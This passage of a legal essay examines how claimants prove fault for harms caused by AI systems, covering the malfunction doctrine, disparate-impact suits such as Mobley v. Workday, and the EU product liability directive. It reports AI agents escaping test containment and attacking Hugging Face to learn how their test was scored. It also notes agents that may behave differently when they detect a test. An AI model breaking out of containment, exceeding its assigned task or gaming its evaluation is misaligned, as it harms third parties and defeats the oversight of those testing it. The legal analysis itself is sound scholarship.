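- **Unlawful behaviour:** the model acts much as a person would, and what it does would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it.
- **Broken safety expectations:** the model violates a clear or concrete expectation of safety held by its user or by third parties.

Both definitions cover a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself. The delivery agent's break-in is a malfunction under the first definition, because a person who broke into a server and destroyed its data would commit a crime.

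Ramakrishnan reasons that such a clear failure suggests the developer either neglected a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He calls a malfunction powerful but not conclusive evidence of negligence, which allows for the possibility that the developer took every reasonable precaution and the model still failed. His argument works only if r in the calculation above is large.

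He rejects the control test because control does little to separate cases that suggest negligence from cases that do not. A developer has as much control over a model it tested for a year as over one it rushed out in a week. This seems right about the developer's care, but control still helps to show which company was careless when several contributed to the system, and whether a user deliberately manipulated the model to make it misbehave.

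Ramakrishnan acknowledges that making breach easier to prove gives claimants less reason to investigate and expose a developer's safety decisions. He replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for information that benefits everyone else. He also observes that claimants investigate anyway. For example, Adam Raine's estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. This second reply is weaker, because Raine's lawyers could not count on a malfunction doctrine that no court had yet adopted. Even with such a doctrine, the prospect of punitive damages might still lead claimants to look for evidence that a developer knew of the danger.

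### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, says the wrong definition of malfunction could penalize developers for adding safety measures. He and Ramakrishnan are the Reporters, or lead drafters, of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of principles on physical harm caused by AI.

In a July 2026 article, Geistfeld criticizes the Third Restatement's rule for products, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. The rule works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate under particular physical conditions. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers usually state an AI system's safety measures as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then counts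 as a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable for it however careful the design, a result Geistfeld calls a perfection tax.

Suppose one chatbot has a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous answers and another has no filter. Under the test of intention, each dangerous answer that gets through the filter is a malfunction. The same answer from the other chatbot may not be one, because its developer never meant to block it. A claimant could still challenge the second chatbot's design, but would lose the easier route of proving a malfunction.

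Geistfeld would return to section 402A of the Second Restatement, which he reads as a warranty that a product will be no more dangerous than consumers expect. Consumers adequately warned that the filter misses some answers do not expect it to catch them all, so a miss is not automatically a malfunction.

Ramakrishnan's proposal largely avoids the objection. Neither of his definitions depends on what the developer intended, and his inference still lets a developer prove that it took care. His test of broken safety expectations is also close to Geistfeld's, but it differs importantly by including the expectations of third parties, such as the server's owner, who never bought the agent or read a warning. If only consumers' expectations counted, the developer could lower the standard it owes the owner by warning the delivery firm that its agents sometimes break into computer systems.

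### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but to stay inside the test environment. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

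If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could easily satisfy the control test, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no deployer or customer involved. It could also satisfy both of Ramakrishnan's definitions, because a person who broke in with stolen credentials would be committing a crime, and other companies reasonably expect OpenAI's experiments to stay on OpenAI's computers. Product liability would be of little use, since it does not cover models that escape while a developer is using them internally. Hugging Face would still have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed it a duty.

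But the reasoning behind the malfunction doctrine fits this case less well than the definitions do. Ramakrishnan infers carelessness because a developer either failed to look for a danger or released a model despite it. OpenAI had not released these agents, and it was testing a dangerous ability, as a careful developer would. If OpenAI was careless, it was careless in how it contained and watched the agents. The inference is sound only if agents escape much more often from tests run by careless developers than from tests run by careful ones.

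METR's findings explain the agents' behaviour in detail but do not settle whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand records of what individual agents did and reasoned, which is more than most claimants could hope for. But their questions were about what the agents did, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

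California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If California proves all this, a negligence claimant relying on the same facts would hardly need to use res ipsa loquitur to infer fault from the attack itself.

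Few claimants could assemble such allegations, and even the state has had trouble. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical reports. A private claimant without subpoenas, and without a famous incident that outsiders had already investigated, would benefit much more from an inference of fault.

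### Failures that careful developers also have

OpenAI's public response to the suit concerns the weakest point of the inference. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that company spokesman Drew Pusateri said California seemed to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If careful developers' agents escape about as often as careless developers' agents, r is close to 1 and an escape is almost no evidence of carelessness.

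Some evidence supports this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Four nonprofits suing five developers go further in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleging that the developers know of no reliable way to control their systems. That allegation suits the nonprofits, who want a court to order the companies to change their practices. It would be awkward for someone suing one of the companies in negligence, because if nothing reliably prevents an escape, a developer that took every available precaution could still have one.

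A failure can result from negligence even if the whole industry shares it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios, though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A jury could likewise decide that every major developer was testing dangerous agents without adequate barriers, but it would need evidence that better precautions were available, which the escapes alone would not provide.

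Incident counts are poor evidence for or against fault. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though Xinhua reports the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Eighty failures in a thousand runs would be alarming, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face experiments alone. To compare developers, a claimant would need to know how many agents each ran, under what conditions, and how each defines a loss of control. The developers hold nearly all of that information.

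Some harms may involve no careless act to infer. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Res ipsa loquitur cannot help a claimant who would have been injured even if the developer had been careful. That claimant needs strict liability, which a later section covers.

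### Systems with no accident history

Prosser wrote that negligence may be inferred even when an accident is "more or less a mystery", but he had in mind accidents whose particular cause was unknown. The barrel in *Byrne* fell for unknown reasons, but it was common knowledge how barrels behave in a well-run warehouse. When a model released last month causes harm, both the cause and the normal behaviour of carefully built models of its kind may be unknown. Its predecessor's record may be a poor guide if the new version has new capabilities.

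Defining malfunctions more precisely does not solve this problem. A jury can learn from criminal law that breaking into a server is wrong, but not how often a careful developer's agent will do it. The question is easier when a chatbot encourages suicide. Developers have known for some time that this can happen, and several now monitor conversations for signs of distress, so such a failure is fairly good evidence that a safeguard was missing. But when agents cooperate in a way no one has seen before, a jury would mostly be guessing.

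Experts can fill gaps in common experience, and they can rerun an AI system, which they could not do with a warehouse accident. The server owner's expert could give the same version of the agent the same task a thousand times, then do so again with the safeguard that the developer allegedly neglected. If the agent broke in a tenth as often with the safeguard, the owner would have a rough estimate of r. The developer could run the same experiment in its defense. Either side's result would be open to dispute, because an agent may behave differently if it detects a test. The owner would also need access to the exact version that caused the harm. But the experiment would replace a guess about careful developers with a measurement. It would also provide evidence about causation, which the owner must still prove after the jury has inferred breach.

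## Disparate impact: unequal results first, then the defendant must justify them

In American discrimination law, a claimant who proves that a practice produces a pattern of unequal results, for example between men and women, can bring a disparate-impact claim without proving that anyone intended them. The defendant must then justify the practice or lose. *Impact Ipsa Loquitur*, an article on consumer lending, compares this to res ipsa loquitur, under which a jury judges a single accident against what it knows of ordinary life, because the unequal results "speak for themselves". Disparate impact gives the claimant more help, since proof of a disparity can shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant, whereas res ipsa loquitur usually only allows the jury to infer negligence.

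### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination, the company relied on high school diplomas and two aptitude tests to fill its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, although white employees who had never met them were doing those jobs well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer shows that they relate to the job.

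In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a suit by workers at Alaskan salmon canneries, the Court weakened the rule. An employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the claimant. Claimants also had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity.

Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. For Title VII claims, the Act sets out three steps, and at each one a single party carries the burdens of both production and persuasion:

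| Step | What must be proved | Who must prove it | Who usually has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A particular practice causes unequal results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Claimant | Deployer |
| Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | Employer and developer |
| Alternative | A less discriminatory practice would meet the employer's needs, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Claimant | Developer |

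A claimant who proves a disparity wins unless the employer justifies the practice. Even then, the claimant can win by proving that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would also meet its needs.

### Challenging an opaque process as a whole

A claim about an opaque AI system could fail because the claimant must identify a specific practice. A screening model may combine hundreds of details from an application, and the effect of each may depend on all the others, so no single detail explains a rejection. The 1991 Act keeps the requirement but lets the court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant demonstrates that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis".

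Opacity usually hurts a claimant, but this clause lets the claimant challenge the entire tool because it is opaque. The employer must then justify the whole tool, including any parts that the employer cannot explain.

The claimant must still prove that the elements are inseparable, which may require an expert with access to the system. Many hiring processes also have stages that are easy to separate. If an employer's records show how many people passed a résumé filter, a personality test and an interview, the court will expect the claimant to identify which stage caused the gap. The clause helps most when the disparity arises inside a single model.

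### Measuring a disparity

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. Their pass rates are 30 and 21 percent, so the ratio is

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the guideline a "general rule of thumb".

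The guideline ignores sample size, so courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, both groups would share the overall pass rate of 25.5 percent. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap between them would vary by chance, would be

√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0195

or about two percentage points. The actual gap of nine points is about 4.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a million. The Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious.

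The two tests can disagree:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 |

With 100 applicants of each sex, the ratio is just as low, but chance could easily explain it. With 10,000 of each, chance is very unlikely to explain the result, but the tool satisfies the four-fifths guideline.

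A claimant can do these sums without seeing the model, but needs the number of applicants and passes in each group. The claimant cannot use them to identify which women the disparity harmed. At the men's pass rate, 90 more women would have passed. Since 790 women were rejected, a rejected woman picked at random has an 11 percent chance of being one of those 90.

Claimants who prove disparate impact under Title VII can win back pay and changes to the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages. When courts could not tell who would have been hired, they have sometimes divided the back pay among the whole group.

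### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley had no such figures when he sued Workday in 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found that one man's experience could not show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging.

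Mobley's amended complaint did better. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin explained that he had to allege facts making it plausible that a disparity existed and that a particular practice caused it, but did not yet have to prove either. She accepted Workday's screening tools as the practice, because rejections by so many different employers suggested a common component. For the disparity, she likened Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants who shared his traits. For causation, she relied on the number and speed of the rejections, his allegation that Workday had used biased training data, and published research on biased algorithms. He did not have to show how the model worked or who got the jobs.

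Lin's comparison makes Mobley's evidence look stronger than it is. If a hundred people with different résumés were all rejected, the cause would probably be something they shared. But Mobley's applications all had the same work history and education, so a tool that marked down one detail of his résumé, unrelated to race, age or disability, could have produced the same rejections. The pattern was a fair reason to open discovery but would be weak proof at trial.

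Lin also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools to reject applicants. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could escape liability by handing hiring decisions to AI. The ruling lets a claimant sue the company that holds the model. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but said Mobley could try to restore them if discovery revealed evidence of intent.

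In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. In July she included people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

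That age claim arises under a separate statute, so the 1991 Act's three steps do not govern it. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that age claimants must still identify a specific practice, as *Wards Cove* required, with no exception for inseparable processes. If the claimants prove a disparity, Workday must persuade the court that its tools relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to prove business necessity, and the claimants cannot win by finding a less discriminatory alternative.

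Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact age claims. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). In June, she ruled that the claimants may also sue under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

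The claimants have had less success getting evidence. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its bias tests or its customers' data on applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and wanted the results for legal advice. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the privilege also covered the testing code.

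CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the applicant data belonged to Workday's customers under its contracts, so Workday did not control it. Some of those customers had already told the claimants to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports it files with the government on the make-up of its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire.

More than three years after Mobley sued, the claimants had won most of the arguments about whether they could bring the case but had lost their bid to get applicant data from Workday. Their own lawyers caused part of the delay. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the lawyers appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months, and that they had never filed a brief Beeler had requested on the customer data and bias tests.

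The privilege ruling could affect many later cases. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. A developer could then learn that its tool is biased without having to tell a claimant. But a party generally cannot rely on privileged material in court while keeping it secret, so Workday would probably have to disclose its test results if it wanted to use them to prove that its tools treat age groups alike.

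Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it would not settle a disparate-impact claim, because other details can stand in for those traits. Mobley's résumé, for example, showed that he graduated in 1995 from a historically Black college.

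### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) against the insurer State Farm relies on group statistics from a survey of about 800 white and Black homeowners. Huskey and a second claimant, Riian Wynn, say State Farm's fraud-detection software put Black homeowners through more hurdles when they filed insurance claims. They sued under the Fair Housing Act, which courts also read to cover disparate impact. NYU Law describes the suit as the first of its kind to use data on a specific insurance company.

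In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the claimants "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities. They got that far without access to the software, but a survey of customers cannot separate the software's effect from that of the staff who handle claims. Cen and colleagues list *Huskey* among the cases in which a defendant disputed its AI's role.

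A magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to the tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that State Farm won a protective order and largely defeated a motion to compel in January 2025. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, and no court had decided whether the software caused a disparity.

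Sometimes a claimant can find the cause of a disparity without seeing inside the system. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and 16 years of perfect rent payments, was refused a flat after SafeRent Solutions scored her application. Its algorithm had not properly counted vouchers, although they covered about 73 percent of the rent. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of these vouchers. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* reports that the case settled for almost $2.3 million. The voucher was one identifiable factor, but the claimants in *Mobley* and *Huskey* may have to test a whole model.

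### Business necessity and less discriminatory models

An employer may find it easy to justify an AI tool. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* cites the scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who argue that companies will typically have "little problem" showing business necessity. Even a detail that stands in for race may help the tool predict something the employer legitimately wants to know.

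The strength of that argument depends on what the model predicts. Amazon once trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to penalise women's résumés. Such a tool might accurately predict whom Amazon used to hire without predicting who would do the job well. An employer that has to prove job-relatedness should have to defend its choice of what to predict as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

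If the employer justifies the unequal results, the claimant can still point to a less discriminatory alternative. The Leadership Conference relies on research into "model multiplicity", the finding that several models can usually make equally accurate predictions on the same problem. Those models may treat groups quite differently.

A developer can search for a fairer model by training many versions with different data, inputs or settings, discarding those that predict too poorly, and comparing the disparities the rest produce. It should then test the best candidate on people whose data it has not used, because one of many versions may look fair by luck. In another method, adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to find inputs that make the first behave in a biased way.

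Suppose the developer of the screening tool in the earlier example trains 50 versions, each correct about 80 percent of the time. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's ranges from 0.70 in the current version to 0.88 in another. If the 0.88 ratio also holds for new applicants, the employer has little reason to keep the current version.

The law requires the claimant to find a less discriminatory alternative, even though the developer could easily search for one. The claimant may need the training data, a lot of computing power and the developer's own measure of accuracy. This step recreates the imbalance that shifting the burden was meant to correct. A court could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to run searches that the claimant's expert designs.

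Even when a search finds a fairer model, the parties can disagree about whether it is accurate enough. A student-borrower group accused the lender Upstart of racial discrimination, estimating that a Howard University graduate would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. An independent monitor found that Upstart's model used no proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates. It also found that fairer models were available. Upstart refused to adopt them because they predicted defaults and early repayments less accurately. The monitor judged the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and believed that a court would require Upstart to switch.

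The monitor's reading makes more sense in practice. If any measurable loss of accuracy excused a developer from adopting an alternative, the developer could reject almost every alternative by measuring accuracy precisely enough.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate or reduce their use of disparate impact. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that the EEOC, which had filed briefs supporting Mobley, has since given disparate impact cases low priority. The agency's 2023 guidance on AI in hiring is also no longer on its website.

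The order changed what the agencies do but not the statutes. Congress wrote the 1991 rules into Title VII, and a president cannot repeal them. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can sue after receiving a right-to-sue notice, even if the agency takes no action. Judge Lin let the age claim in *Mobley* proceed for a wider group about three weeks after the order. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over an AI model that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers.

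Private claimants do lose the EEOC's help. Unlike them, the agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates a charge, before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

### Abnormal accident rates in place of group disparities

Courts could apply a similar structure to accidents. The owner of the server would first prove that the delivery agent breaks into computers abnormally often. The developer would then have to prove that whatever made the agent dangerous was necessary for its work. If it did so, the owner could still win by identifying a safer design that works as well. (Hiller and Sewell would extend their own proposed presumption to discrimination, as the next section explains.)

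Part of this already exists in product liability law, where many American states require a claimant who challenges a design to show a reasonable alternative. The larger change would be to require the developer to justify itself based on an accident rate alone. That would help with the main weakness of res ipsa loquitur for new AI systems, because the jury would have a measured rate instead of having to guess what is normal. But three things that make disparate impact workable are missing or harder to find here.

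Showing unequal results requires a comparison group. In the hiring example, the men and women applied for the same job and went through the same tool. The delivery agent's break-ins have no such natural comparison. The owner could compare the agent with a rival's agent, its own earlier version or human staff, and might get a different answer each time. A rival's agent may break in less often only because its customers never give it passwords. Rerunning the same agent with and without a safeguard, as the previous section suggested, would be fairer, but it requires access to the agent.

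Comparing two systems' accident rates requires a count of how often each was used. Suppose the owner learns of nine break-ins by the agent and three by a rival's. If each agent performed a million tasks, the first agent's rate is three times the rival's. If the first performed three million tasks and the rival's performed one million, the rates are equal. Even with a million tasks each, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors because there were so few break-ins. The hiring gap was 4.6 standard errors, although the two rates were proportionally much closer. Serious accidents are rare, so a dangerous system could do a lot of harm before there is enough data to show that it is dangerous.

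Employment law makes counting easier by requiring large employers to keep and file workforce records. Records of an AI agent's use may be scattered, as the applicant data was in *Mobley*. The developer may know how often all its agents ran, while each delivery firm is the only one that knows what tasks it gave them.

**An agreed meaning of necessity.** In hiring, the job provides a reference point. An employer can show that warehouse staff must lift heavy boxes, even if people disagree about how heavy. An agent that books deliveries in many companies' systems may need to find and use passwords, but that ability may also have made the break-in possible, and the owner of the server gets no benefit from the agent. A court would have to decide whether "necessary" means that the agent could not work without this ability, or only that it would be slower or more expensive.

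Negligence law has a more suitable test, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. A court could keep that test but reverse the burden of proof. Once the owner proved an abnormal break-in rate, the developer would have to show that further precautions would have cost more than the expected harm. *Impact Ipsa Loquitur* notes that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called rules of this type "reverse Learned Hand tests". This seems better than importing "business necessity", because the developer can produce the test results and cost estimates it would need.

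### Objections to liability based on statistics

One objection is that an unequal result may have nothing to do with the practice being challenged. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court stressed that the claimant must prove causation at the start. *Impact Ipsa Loquitur* calls requiring so much initial proof "wrongheaded", at least in consumer finance, because even the lender may not understand how its algorithm produces a disparity. But dropping the causation requirement would hold a deployer responsible for inequalities it did not create. With AI, an expert who has access to the tool can test causation by changing one part of it, running the same applications again and measuring whether the gap shrinks. As a middle course, a court could require the claimant to show a disparity and the developer to permit that test.

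A claimant who looks for enough patterns will also find one by chance. If a claimant tests 20 unrelated groups or types of accident, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Courts can guard against this by requiring a larger gap or a second sample. The gap of 4.6 standard errors in the hiring example would still be statistically significant if the claimant had made 20 comparisons.

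Critics also fear that liability for unequal results pushes employers to alter results to make them more equal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. The Court did allow employers to consider fairness when they design a test. Choosing a fairer model before anyone applies is closer to that than to discarding results afterwards, though choosing it because of its racial results may still invite a challenge. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports growing doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional, especially after the Court's 2023 decision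 against race-conscious college admissions.

Accident rates raise a similar concern about incentives, but not the constitutional one. A developer could lower its measured rate by making the agent safer, but also by refusing difficult work, blaming customers for incidents or not looking for incidents. Independent counts and comparisons between agents that do similar tasks would help.

A more basic objection is that a statistic describes a group, not the claimant. Some developers will have high accident rates because of bad luck or dangerous work, and some careful ones will have to pay damages. But shifting the burden gives the developer a chance to show what made its case different. The objection is stronger when nobody can explain what happened. Back pay divided among rejected applicants spreads the resulting error across a group, whereas a $400,000 award to the server's owner puts all of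 it on one developer.

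## Presumptions triggered by complexity or refusal to disclose

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof because the claimant has no way to get the evidence. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged an employer's pay supplements. According to the headnote in ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), there was evidence that women earned less on average than men, but only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements. A woman at the company therefore could not show which criterion had lowered her pay.

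The European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large group of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. According to a summary by the Czech government's Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, the Court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a pay system discriminates unless it is transparent. To meet its burden, the employer would have to show how it had applied its criteria, so the system would no longer be secret.

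American claimants under the 1991 Act must identify the practice that caused a disparity or prove that its elements are inseparable. In *Danfoss*, the employer's secrecy excused the claimant from doing either. The rule suited the facts because the employer knew its criteria and could disclose them. The EU's new product liability directive applies the same idea to defective products and also covers cases in which the developer discloses everything but the claimant still can't prove what went wrong.

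### What a plausible claim unlocks

The European Union's directive does not protect business data, so suppose that the delivery agent breaks into a family's home server and destroys their photo archive. Under Article 9, the developer must disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. Server records that trace the break-in to the agent might well be enough. The family should not have to identify the flaw in the agent before they can get that evidence, which eases the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe.

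The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties. It can accept redacted documents, or restrict who may read documents and attend hearings. The developer can request evidence from the family, such as their server's security settings, if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim.

The EU directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, add that a developer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. Courts can also order the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form. Such an order would have been useful in the MiDAS litigation, where a state agency proposed to print its database screen by screen. But Article 9 covers only evidence already at the developer's disposal, and running a new test goes beyond compiling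 existing records.

These powers are a large change in countries where claimants have traditionally had little access to the other side's files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged the directive goes beyond existing Belgian rules on producing documents. The law firm also warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. After *Mobley*, American firms were advised to put lawyers in charge of testing, but this might not keep a developer's safety tests out of a European court if the lawyers were its own employees.

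The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The delivery firm may hold the instructions and passwords it gave the agent, but it would be a defendant under the directive only in special circumstances, such as if it had put its own brand on the agent. Otherwise, the family would depend on national law to get that evidence.

### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

Once the case is under way, Article 10 offers the family five routes to a presumption:

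| What triggers it | What the court presumes | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Show from other evidence that the agent was safe |
| Agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the breach did not make the agent unsafe |
| Obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | Defect | Show that someone manipulated the agent |
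| Agent is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Show another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood |

The presumption for failing to disclose is considerably stronger than the American one under Rule 37(e), because Article 10 does not require proof that the developer meant to deprive the claimant of the evidence. In a dispute like the one over Tesla's missing snapshot, a European court could presume a defect without deciding whether the company acted intentionally.

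However, a developer can't disclose a record it never kept. The directive partly addresses this problem through the presumption that applies when a product breaks safety rules. The recitals extend that presumption to products that lack the logging equipment the law requires. The family would not have to prove what the missing log would have shown.

How useful that is depends on which safety rules are in force. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus has delayed a core part of the Act. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties take effect. Until then, they will have to find a breach of some other mandatory rule, perhaps one on machinery or medical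 devices, or use a different route. Even after the duties take effect, a delivery agent may not count as high-risk.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and explain that a claimant should not have to prove an undisputed defect. This suggests that the rule is narrow. The rule probably covers an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server while booking deliveries, but it may not cover a chatbot that gives subtly bad medical advice.

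The presumption of causation is also weaker for new kinds of failure. Under the recitals, courts should decide mainly from similar cases whether a defect typically causes a particular kind of damage. A court knows what faulty brakes do to a car, but it might find no earlier case in which a delivery agent attacked a server.

### Likely instead of proved

The rule on excessive difficulties is designed for systems that nobody can explain. It applies even when the developer has disclosed its evidence, if technical or scientific complexity still makes it too hard for the family to prove a defect, causation or both. The family must then show only that the missing element is likely.

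Under the European Union's recitals, claimants must argue that their case is difficult to prove, but they don't have to prove the difficulty. Nor do they have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how those make causation harder to establish, which would require an expert. Signs of complexity include the use of machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings.

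The directive does not define "likely". Its recitals contrast the word with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, so the rule helps claimants most where the normal standard is strict. In Ireland, where claimants ordinarily need only show that something is more likely than not, the rule may change very little.

The effect is larger when both elements are in doubt. Suppose a court would normally want to be 90 percent sure that the agent was defective, and 90 percent sure that any such defect destroyed the archive. The chance that both are true would be

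0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81 percent. If the court treats 60 percent as likely, the family can win both presumptions when the combined chance is only

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

American claimants can also win when the combined probability of breach and causation is low, because juries consider the two separately. But the change is large for a court used to requiring near-certainty.

National laws may move the threshold further. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than its text. The DIHK, Germany's national body for chambers of commerce, told parliament that the government's bill changed the burden of proof more broadly than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork.

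### How a developer can rebut

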